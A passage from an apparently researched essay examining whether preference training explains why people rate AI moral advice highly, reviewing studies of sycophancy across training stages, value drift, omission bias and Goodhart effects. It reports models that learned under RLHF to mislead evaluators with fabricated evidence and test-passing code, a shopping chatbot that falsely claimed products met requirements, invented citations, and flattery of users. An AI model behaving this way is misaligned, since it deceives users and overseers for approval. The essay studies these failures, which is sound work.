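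This bias may not carry over to moral advice. "I'm not sure" makes an answer about a capital city less useful, but "I think you were wrong" can make criticism easier to accept. Hedging is a feature of receptive language, and participants in Isley and colleagues' study preferred the more receptive replies. Zhou's results suggest that preference training can teach a style that raters reward, and Isley's show that a different style makes moral advice more appealing. Together, these results make it plausible that preference training raised the ratings of moral advice by changing its wording, but neither team tested the whole sequence from training to wording to ratings.

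The training explanation could still be correct if wording turned out not to matter, because raters can also reward a reply's verdict. They did so in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, where the supportive and critical replies shared a style.

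## Comparing models before and after preference training

If preference training causes the high ratings, people should rate a model's moral advice more highly after that training than before. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people rated moral advice from successive checkpoints of one model. Researchers have instead compared ratings of two related models with different training, or tracked something easier to measure, such as sycophancy, through the stages of training.

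### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues is the closest to a staged rating study. They took 60 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person to save five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. The team also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

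OpenAI trained the newer model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. It trained text-davinci-002 by SFT instead, using both answers that people had written and answers from earlier models that people had given the top score, seven out of seven. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes this difference, and Scale was in a position to know because it supplied OpenAI with the human feedback.

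text-davinci-002 had already learned from approval, because the answers it was trained to imitate were selected using people's scores. Comparing it with the RLHF model therefore tests what RLHF adds to that earlier training, not the whole effect of learning from approval.

One group of 77 people read a mix of answers from humans and text-davinci-002, and a separate group of 76 read a mix from humans and text-davinci-003. Each person saw about 46 answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. An answer scored 1 if they agreed with both, 0.5 if they agreed with one and 0 if they agreed with neither.

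In the table, t is the average lead divided by its standard error, and d is the lead in standard deviations.

| Scenarios | Model | t | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | text-davinci-002 | 1.92 | 0.31 | No significant difference |
| Personal dilemmas | text-davinci-003 | 4.15 | 0.67 | Model ahead |
| Impersonal dilemmas | Both | 1.73 | 0.19 | No significant difference |
| Non-moral choices | Both | 5.12 | 0.58 | Humans ahead |

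The first two rows look like what the causal claim predicts, since only the model with RLHF had a significant lead. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two differ. Garcia and colleagues did not report a direct test of one model against the other, but the published figures allow a rough one. If the two leads have similar standard errors, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large, so

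z ≈ (4.15 − 1.92) / √2 ≈ 1.6

If the two models' true leads were equal, a difference at least this large would arise about 11% of the time. The study was also too small to settle the matter, because even if the true difference were as large as the observed one, a study of this size would find it significant only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 240 raters per model.

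The models may differ in more than the use of RLHF. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have learned from better examples as well as by a different method. It also wrote more, and Scale found that its summaries were about 65% longer than those of text-davinci-002 under identical prompts. Length probably doesn't explain the result, though, because Garcia and colleagues found that it did not predict agreement.

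### Why raters may have agreed with the newer model

The verdicts are a more promising explanation. In personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 approved of the harmful act less often than people did. Words such as "lives" and "save", which are common in arguments for sacrificing one person to help many, predicted disagreement from raters. The model may have gained agreement by reliably giving the answer that most people favour.

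An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 70% of people reject pushing the man off the bridge. A randomly chosen rater and a randomly chosen human answer will give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always rejects the act will match the rater 70% of the time, which gives it a 12-point lead on the verdict question even if its reasoning is no better than that in the human answers.

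Preference training could produce this kind of consistency, since strong optimization can turn a modest majority preference into something a model does almost every time. If so, preference training would explain the lead on these dilemmas, and the lead would reflect popular verdicts rather than better arguments. The scores can't confirm this because they combine agreement with the verdict and with the justification.

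The non-moral choices count against the broader causal claim that RLHF makes people agree more with whatever a model writes. If that were true, the human lead on these choices should have been smaller against text-davinci-003, but Garcia and colleagues found no significant variation in that lead across their sets of answers (p = 0.72).

They did find significant variation in the personal dilemmas, but that test included a third set of answers, which another 77 people rated. In this set, text-davinci-003 had rewritten text-davinci-002's answers to sound more human, using simple language, fewer than 120 characters and occasional typing errors. The rewritten answers had no significant lead over the human ones (t = 0.94). The test covered all three sets together, so it doesn't show that the two original models differed.

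There is a hint of a much larger effect outside moral questions. Scale asked both models to explain how they had classified restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and its workers preferred the explanation from text-davinci-003 about 75% of the time in a sample of 100. Only the older model had an example to follow, so the prompts favoured that model if anything. But Scale had also supplied the feedback for training, so its workers may have shared the tastes that the newer model had learned to satisfy.

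### Sycophancy at each stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from different training stages, but they measured sycophancy rather than ratings of moral advice. They chose SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because the developers of these models publish a checkpoint from each stage and most of the training data. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy, often without examining the stages before it.

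The team used three existing tests:

- In the first, the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly and the user then pushes back. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
- In the second, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is how often it chooses the user's position, so 50% is neutral.
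- In the third, called ELEPHANT, the model responds to requests for advice, to Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and to statements containing questionable assumptions. The score averages how often it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

All figures in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
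|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
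| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, counting the decreases, the average change was only about 0.3 points. In every case, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training.

In some cases, that last figure understates the importance of preference training, because even the base models had high scores. Tülu 3's tendency to echo opinions, for example, rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, or 36%. The comparable share for OLMo 3 was about 22%, which is smaller but still not negligible.

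ELEPHANT is the most relevant test because it includes requests for personal advice, and its results show a much clearer pattern. SFT raised the score by 27 to 35 points, while preference training raised it by 4 points for OLMo 3 and slightly lowered it for the other two models. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply at SFT in all three. Raters may like advice partly because it validates people's feelings, but these models had largely learned to do that before preference training began.

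The final column complicates the comparison because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after preference training. This stage is designed for tasks with checkable results. OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions rose by 11.7 points during it, over five times as much as during preference training. A finished model's sycophancy can therefore come from this later stage, though few people would suspect it.

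These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. Their developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training, whereas text-davinci-003 was trained using RLHF with a reward model. In the one pair of checkpoints that Shapira and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning did increase sycophancy. The base models' scores are also less certain, because those models often produced malformed answers that Yang and colleagues had to filter out.

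The small size of the models Yang and colleagues studied may not be the main problem. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported applying only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the public versions on tests covering alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this and cautioned against assuming that it holds for other model families. None of their tests measured how people rate moral advice, but the finding makes it harder to dismiss Yang and colleagues' results as peculiar to small models.

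### The examples that taught agreement

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity on answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and averaged the differences to get a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 roughly doubled the sycophancy scores that a judge model gave their answers to 20 new prompts. Adding it had almost no effect on OLMo 3, though subtracting it did reduce sycophancy.

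The team then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated the direction. On average, SFT and preference examples were about equally sycophantic for SmolLM3, while preference examples scored somewhat higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from SFT. The team concluded that exposure to sycophancy is probably greatest during SFT.

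Counting examples is a poor way to compare the two stages, however. A model imitates every example in SFT, but in preference training it learns from the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Two equally flattering answers therefore teach it little about flattery, even if both score high. In all three model families, the preferred answers were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, which is consistent with the lean toward agreement that Bhattacharjee's team found in human choices. The preference data thus pushed toward sycophancy but produced little consistent change in the models.

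The highest-scoring SFT datasets often involved personas, with named characters and words like "glad" and "pleased", while the lowest-scoring datasets were drier and more factual. A model could learn a warm, agreeable manner by imitating cheerful characters, even if no rater had preferred it.

### The views models express

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for the content of advice, measuring the stance a model takes on contested issues, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint answered each of 550 questions, covering 11 topics, five times, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

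Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The Alpaca dataset contains model-written answers to instructions, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its support for immigration by 15 points and hardly affected neutrality.

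The researchers then applied three methods of preference training: RLHF with a reward model, DPO, and a variant of DPO called SimPO. They used two popular collections of preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and describe the resulting changes as minimal. The table shows the change in the probability of a neutral answer, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | RLHF | DPO | SimPO |
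|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

"Minimal" seems too strong for some of these changes. They are smaller than the 38-point change from WildChat, but SimPO's effect on the topic of climate change is larger than the 15-point change from Alpaca that the team treats as evidence that SFT matters. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases. SFT usually seems to have set the models' stances, and preference training sometimes made them take sides more.

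Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training had limited effects because the preferred and rejected answers seldom expressed different values. They found that most pairs differed mainly in tone, length or writing style. They then made a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive answers. DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. RLHF still changed almost nothing, apparently because the penalty for drifting kept the model close to its SFT version, and its stances moved more when the penalty was weaker.

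These results fit the wording explanation well. If people's comparisons mostly reward style, preference training could make moral advice sound better without changing the recommendations the model learned in SFT. The man with the trust fund would get the same verdict in more appealing words. But Bhatia and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the answers, so their results don't show that the change in style would raise ratings.

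### Biases from chatbot training

There is also evidence that training a model as a chatbot can make its moral judgments worse. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias.

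In a second study of 474 people, the team varied the wording and found that most of the models also leaned toward answering "no". Suppose the man with the trust fund asked, "Should I tell my spouse?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should I keep this from my spouse?" A model with a strong enough bias would answer "no" both times, so its advice would depend on how he phrased the question.

A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found the same two biases. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. One of those models, GPT-4o, had outscored Appiah in Dillion's study.

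Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong forms of both biases. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, the kind of fine-tuning must matter.

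The comparison still doesn't isolate preference training, because Meta's chatbot had also gone through SFT and either stage could have introduced the biases. Yang's and Bhatia's results give some reason to suspect SFT. Cheung and colleagues nevertheless draw a lesson about approval, warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

The warning is reasonable whichever stage caused the bias. A rater who sees one question and one answer can't tell that the model would contradict itself if the question were reversed. A model with this bias could therefore earn excellent ratings, and those ratings would give developers little help in finding it. This supports the gap claim but doesn't explain why the ratings are high, since raters presumably weren't rewarding a bias they couldn't see.

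### What sycophancy and values leave out

Sycophancy, expressed values and omission bias are easier to track across checkpoints than human ratings, but none is a close substitute for them. A training stage could raise ratings through more tactful wording, as Isley and colleagues' rewrites did, without changing the stance a model takes or how often it gives in to a user.

The link between sycophancy and ratings may also be weaker when the raters are bystanders. A checkpoint could become less sycophantic and still get higher ratings from them, for example by learning to organize its reasons better. The tests also count some behaviour as sycophantic that isn't a fault. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation this way even when the reply also criticizes the user.

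For these reasons, the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* shouldn't be read as a claim about ratings. Yang and colleagues give good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in three small models. This weakens versions of the training explanation in which models earn approval through flattery learned in preference training, but it has much less bearing on versions in which they learn to be clear, tactful or thorough.

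### Approval passed on through examples

Even for sycophancy, finding that the habit arises during supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule out raters' approval as its cause, because approval can also influence the examples that a model imitates.

One way human feedback can shape a model is through selection, as with text-davinci-002. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of gentle and blunt replies to the trust-fund letter, and raters give the top mark to 30% of the gentle replies and 10% of the blunt ones. If developers keep only the replies with top marks, 75% of them will be gentle. A new model trained to imitate those replies will be gentle about 75% of the time, without a reward model or any direct comparison of answers.

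Preference training can also affect SFT models through data written by other models. Yang and colleagues point out that leading models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data for the models they studied. Bhatia and colleagues' SFT data have the same problem. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, and Stanford researchers generated Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in Garcia and colleagues' study.

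The earlier example of preference training shows how this could mislead someone comparing checkpoints. An older model that started out gentle half the time was gentle 88% of the time after preference training at β = 0.25. Suppose that model writes the SFT examples for a new model that also starts out gentle half the time. Learning to imitate them makes the new model gentle 88% of the time. Its own preference training, with the same raters and the same β, then raises this to 98%. Someone comparing the new model's checkpoints would attribute 38 points to SFT and 10 to preference training, although the raters' preference for gentleness caused the whole increase.

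In a later update, Google DeepMind's team reported that filtering undesirable examples out of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often works surprisingly poorly. If the same is true of flattery, a new model might learn it from an older one even after developers delete the most obviously flattering answers from the training data.

Nobody has measured how much of the sycophancy in SFT data came from approval in this way. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of human-written Reddit comments, scored lower on their sycophancy direction than either the SFT data or the preference data for all three models. We would expect this if preference-trained models had added sycophancy to the SFT data, but Reddit comments may also be blunter than most human writing.

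Indirect influence also makes the training explanation harder to refute. If its defenders can trace any effect of SFT back to raters of an earlier model, no comparison of checkpoints will count against the explanation. A fair test needs SFT examples that no preference-trained model wrote or helped to select.

InstructGPT comes close to meeting that condition, because contractors wrote the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training still raised approval above the level SFT had reached. Their raters judged answers to general requests, not moral advice, but the result is the clearest sign that preference training can raise ratings directly, and not only by shaping the examples that later models imitate.

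## Checking advice against standards other than approval

If preference training raises the ratings of moral advice, the advice may have improved just as much. To find out, researchers need an independent standard, a measure that developers did not train the model to score well on. A Goodhart effect appears when training raises approval while the independent standard stays level or falls. To show one, researchers need to measure both approval and the standard before and after training. Most studies of moral advice test only finished models, so they can reveal a gap between approval and quality but not whether training caused it.

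Few moral questions have an agreed answer that could act as the standard. Researchers have several substitutes, and each leaves something out.

| Standard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on tasks with known answers | Whether training raised approval without raising accuracy | Whether the same happens with advice that nobody can mark |
| Regret once the outcome is known | Advice that pleased people and then let them down | Harm to others that the person advised doesn't mind |
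| Effects on the person advised | Whether advice changes more than opinions of the adviser | Whether a change in behaviour is for the better |
| Noticing what matters | Important facts that the advice ignores | How much weight each fact deserves |
| Agreement with the spread of human judgment | False certainty and missing points of view | Which view is right |
| Consistency | Advice that changes when only the wording of the question does | Whether consistent advice is good |

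The list excludes ratings from ethicists, such as those on the small panel in Meincke and colleagues' pilot, because they still measure approval, though by better-informed judges.

### Tasks with known answers

All four numbers are easiest to collect on tasks where researchers can mark answers right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

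The team trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an argument or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

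| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more coherently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

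In a comparison run, Wen's team rewarded the model only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the flawed rewards, which is good evidence that the flawed rewards taught the models to mislead. The run also shows the opposite error, in which better advice doesn't win more approval. The comparison reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the reading model's arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

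Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the reading task. The code had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the text. Because the model being trained couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training had little to reward except persuasion. When they reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

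They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full text to both the model and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original team's defence, also given in the post on ICLR Blogposts, is that real evaluators work with limited information too. The critics found that the code had cut off the text of roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models. Their results therefore cast doubt on the size of the effect in the reading task and weaken the programming result without overturning it. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading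 answers, and say that training on users' feedback has already done so in real products.

Training on a general reward model improved accuracy in the version of the reading task where the judge could check answers against the text, but not in the version where it couldn't. Moral advice falls somewhere in between. Readers of the trust-fund letter see the whole letter, so they can notice when a reply ignores the spouse's long hours. But they can't ask the spouse anything, and nobody can tell them afterwards which reply was right. Preference training is therefore more likely to improve the parts of advice that raters can check against the letter than the parts they can't.

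Anyone with enough time can check the factual parts of advice, such as the sources a model cites. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested citations from twelve checkpoints of openly available models. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after later training. A simple scoring model that used surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed, scored the later checkpoints' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

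That looks like a Goodhart effect, but Naboulsi concludes only that it might be one. The study had predicted that invented citations would increase most where the pressure to invent them was greatest, and they did not. The trained models may simply have been better at following the instruction to supply sources. Settling the question would require changing the reward and training again, as Wen's team did in their comparison run.

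### Regret

People often learn later whether practical advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which models had it. The customer scored 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, less for a more expensive one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable.

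Another language model played the customers and supplied the feedback. When these customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions met the requirement when they didn't. This is a Goodhart effect in advice, although the raters were simulated.

The team trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then tried one chatbot or the other:

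| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, even though one gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the customer did.

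Shoppers set their own goals, so their regret is a fair test of the advice. Regret is a less reliable test of moral advice. If the man with the trust fund tells his spouse and the marriage ends, he may bitterly regret it even though the advice was right. He may never regret keeping the secret if nobody finds out, even as his spouse goes on working long hours without knowing about the money that makes them unnecessary. A later rating from the spouse would capture some of what his own rating leaves out.

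### Following advice and benefiting from it

Researchers can also ask whether advice helped the person. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

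Following the advice brought no detectable extra benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

The study doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was useless. All participants talked to the model, either for advice on a problem or about something pleasant, so the study can't compare the model's advice with a friend's advice or with no conversation. It also has no measurements from before preference training, so it can't reveal a Goodhart effect.

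Whether people follow advice is too closely tied to whether they approve of it to be a good standard by itself. In Luettgau and colleagues' data, people who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to do so. An exploratory analysis also linked flattery by the model to more advice-following. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Landes and colleagues, who varied the justifications given for AI moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice.

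Well-being is also an imperfect standard for moral advice, because doing the right thing can make someone unhappy. Confessing might make the man with the trust fund miserable for weeks, and this study followed no one for longer than that. Willingness to make amends is closer to what matters morally, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattery reduced it while raising ratings.

### Donations after a conversation

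Maier and colleagues tested whether highly rated advice changes a moral choice that involves real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed their decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

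In the table, d is the difference in standard deviations.

| | GPT-5.5 | Human adviser | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Perceived agreement and reassurance (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |

Despite these large differences, people gave similar amounts whoever advised them, or if no one did. They donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Neither donations nor people's confidence in their decisions differed significantly.

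The study can't rule out a moderate effect on donations. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the model group from about £10 below the control group to £1 above it. The evidence that the two kinds of adviser had the same effect is somewhat stronger. People who chatted with an adviser had named a provisional amount beforehand, and after adjusting for that amount there was still no significant difference between model and human.

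The model probably received higher ratings partly because the human advisers put in less effort. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the model wrote 525. The model also shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations more often. The advisers were paid strangers typing short replies, which made them a weak comparison group, like the undergraduates in Aharoni and colleagues' study.

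The model also explicitly or implicitly affirmed the advisee's plan more often than human advisers did, in 87% of chats compared with 47%. Outright challenges were rare from both, at 0% for the model and 3% for the humans. The bluntness of Reddit, the main objection to Cheng and colleagues' comparison, can't explain this gap because the human advisers were other participants.

However, agreement doesn't seem to explain much of the ratings. Among people who talked to the model, those who felt it agreed with them rated its advice only slightly higher (r = 0.25, or about 6% of the variation). Perceived rationality was much more strongly correlated with quality ratings (r = 0.63). The correlation with agreement might have been higher if the model had disagreed with more people, since almost everyone in this group received some affirmation.

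Equal donations show that large differences in approval can come with no detectable difference in what people do. This doesn't mean the model's advice was bad, since nobody can say how much of a lottery prize a person ought to give away.

### What the model recommends when nobody is there to please

Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision to GPT-5.5 without a conversation. It gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 of 20 trials, both when prompted as the participant and when prompted as the adviser. In real chats, it suggested an amount 64% of the time, and its average suggestion was £36.70. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.90 on average.

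The researchers think the model accommodated the user's perspective. In their view, human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the model came to resemble its users during the conversation. If so, a model's answers depend partly on the user rather than simply revealing stable dispositions, and tests that question a model in isolation may not predict how it will advise real people.

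Alternatively, the model may have behaved as a good adviser should. The prize belongs to the advisee, who may have rent to pay. Someone who would give away an entire windfall can sensibly suggest that a friend give a third of theirs. If so, £97 and £36.70 are answers to different questions, and the lower figure in conversation reflects respect for the other person's choice.

The trials with the adviser prompt count somewhat against this alternative. The model had the adviser's role in those trials and still chose £97, so the role alone didn't lower the figure. But nobody was there to tell the model their wishes, so it had none to respect.

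The average suggestion is compatible with both readings, but they predict different conversations. If the model was mainly accommodating people, its suggestions should rise and fall with the amounts they first named, and it should rarely mention that it would give everything. A respectful adviser could state that view, explain it and then help the person find an amount they were comfortable with.

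Respect for choice is also a weaker defence when the user owes something to someone else. A lottery winner doesn't owe a charity a donation in the way that the man with the trust fund owes his spouse honesty. If a model would tell him to confess when asked in the abstract, but helped him plan his silence once he said he preferred it, respect for his money or his freedom would not excuse the change.

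### Noticing what matters

An adviser has to notice the important facts before weighing them. Kilov and colleagues tested this ability in six models, first on published cases and then on new ones that contained irrelevant details.

Each answer in these experiments had five parts. The writer listed the morally relevant facts, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. Kilov and colleagues report significant differences from laypeople on some parts and not on others:

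| Part of the answer | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant facts | Four models ahead | Three models behind |
| Weighing them | Three models ahead | Two models behind |
| Explaining why they matter | One model ahead | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | One model ahead | No difference |
| Naming missing information | Four models ahead | One model ahead |

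The models' weakness on the new cases was thus in the early steps, not in their explanations or conclusions. A model can overlook an important fact and still explain clearly why a less important one matters. This weakness may be harder to see with letters to an advice column, because the writer has already chosen which facts to mention. Somebody typing a rambling account into a chatbot has done less to select the relevant facts.

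These experiments are not fully independent of approval, because lay raters decided which answer did better at each step. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters. GPT-4o, one of the three models that did not fall behind, also rewrote the new cases, which could have given it an advantage in answering them.

A stricter version would list the relevant facts beforehand and count how many each answer uses, much as Zhu and Lazar did with philosophers' marking schemes. For the trust-fund letter, researchers could hide the spouse's working hours among details about the house and the couple's holidays. People who disagree about whether he should confess could still agree that a reply that never mentions the hours has missed something important. Researchers would also need to test checkpoints from before and after preference training, which nobody has done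 with cases like these.

### The spread of human judgment

When people disagree about a dilemma, researchers can use the disagreement as the standard. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. They had a model retell each one in more neutral terms, partly so that other models would be less likely to recognize it. They asked ten models for repeated verdicts, as many for each dilemma as people had given, and compared the proportions of human and model verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable. If 60% of people's verdicts and 95% of a model's are that the behaviour is acceptable, the gap is 35 percentage points.

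The best individual models differed from human judgment by an average of 25 points. They came close when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap grew to about 34 points when people were almost evenly split. In those cases, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Strong preference training could produce this pattern by amplifying a preference held by a modest majority of raters. The study tested only finished models, so it can't confirm this cause. Supervised fine-tuning on one-sided examples might have the same effect.

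The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. However, the study compared a handful of models with thousands of commenters, and a single human columnist would probably have a narrow range too.

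A model can match the spread of opinion and still give bad advice. A majority can be wrong, and Reddit's users don't represent humanity as a whole. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on whether the man with the trust fund should confess. A model that advised him to confess in 60% of conversations and to keep quiet in the other 40% would match public opinion perfectly, but the advice he got would depend on luck. The model would also fail any test of consistency. It would be better to use this standard to check whether the model explains, within a single answer, why reasonable people disagree.

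Russo and colleagues tried to produce more pluralistic answers. They drew up sets of values that people tend to mention for each topic and asked models to reason from them. This cut the average gap in verdicts to 8 points, from 22 when they simply pooled the models' answers. They then combined several of these perspectives into a single answer and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary one. People recognized the combined answers as more pluralistic and found them about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

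Raters can therefore notice that an answer is broader and still barely prefer it. Under the earlier formula for preference training, with β = 0.25, a 51.6% preference would raise a model's use of broader answers from 50% to about 56%, compared with 88% for the gentle replies in the earlier example. If raters of moral advice generally share these preferences, training on them will do much more to make advice gentle than to make it represent the range of views people hold.

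## How far a training explanation weakens the evidence

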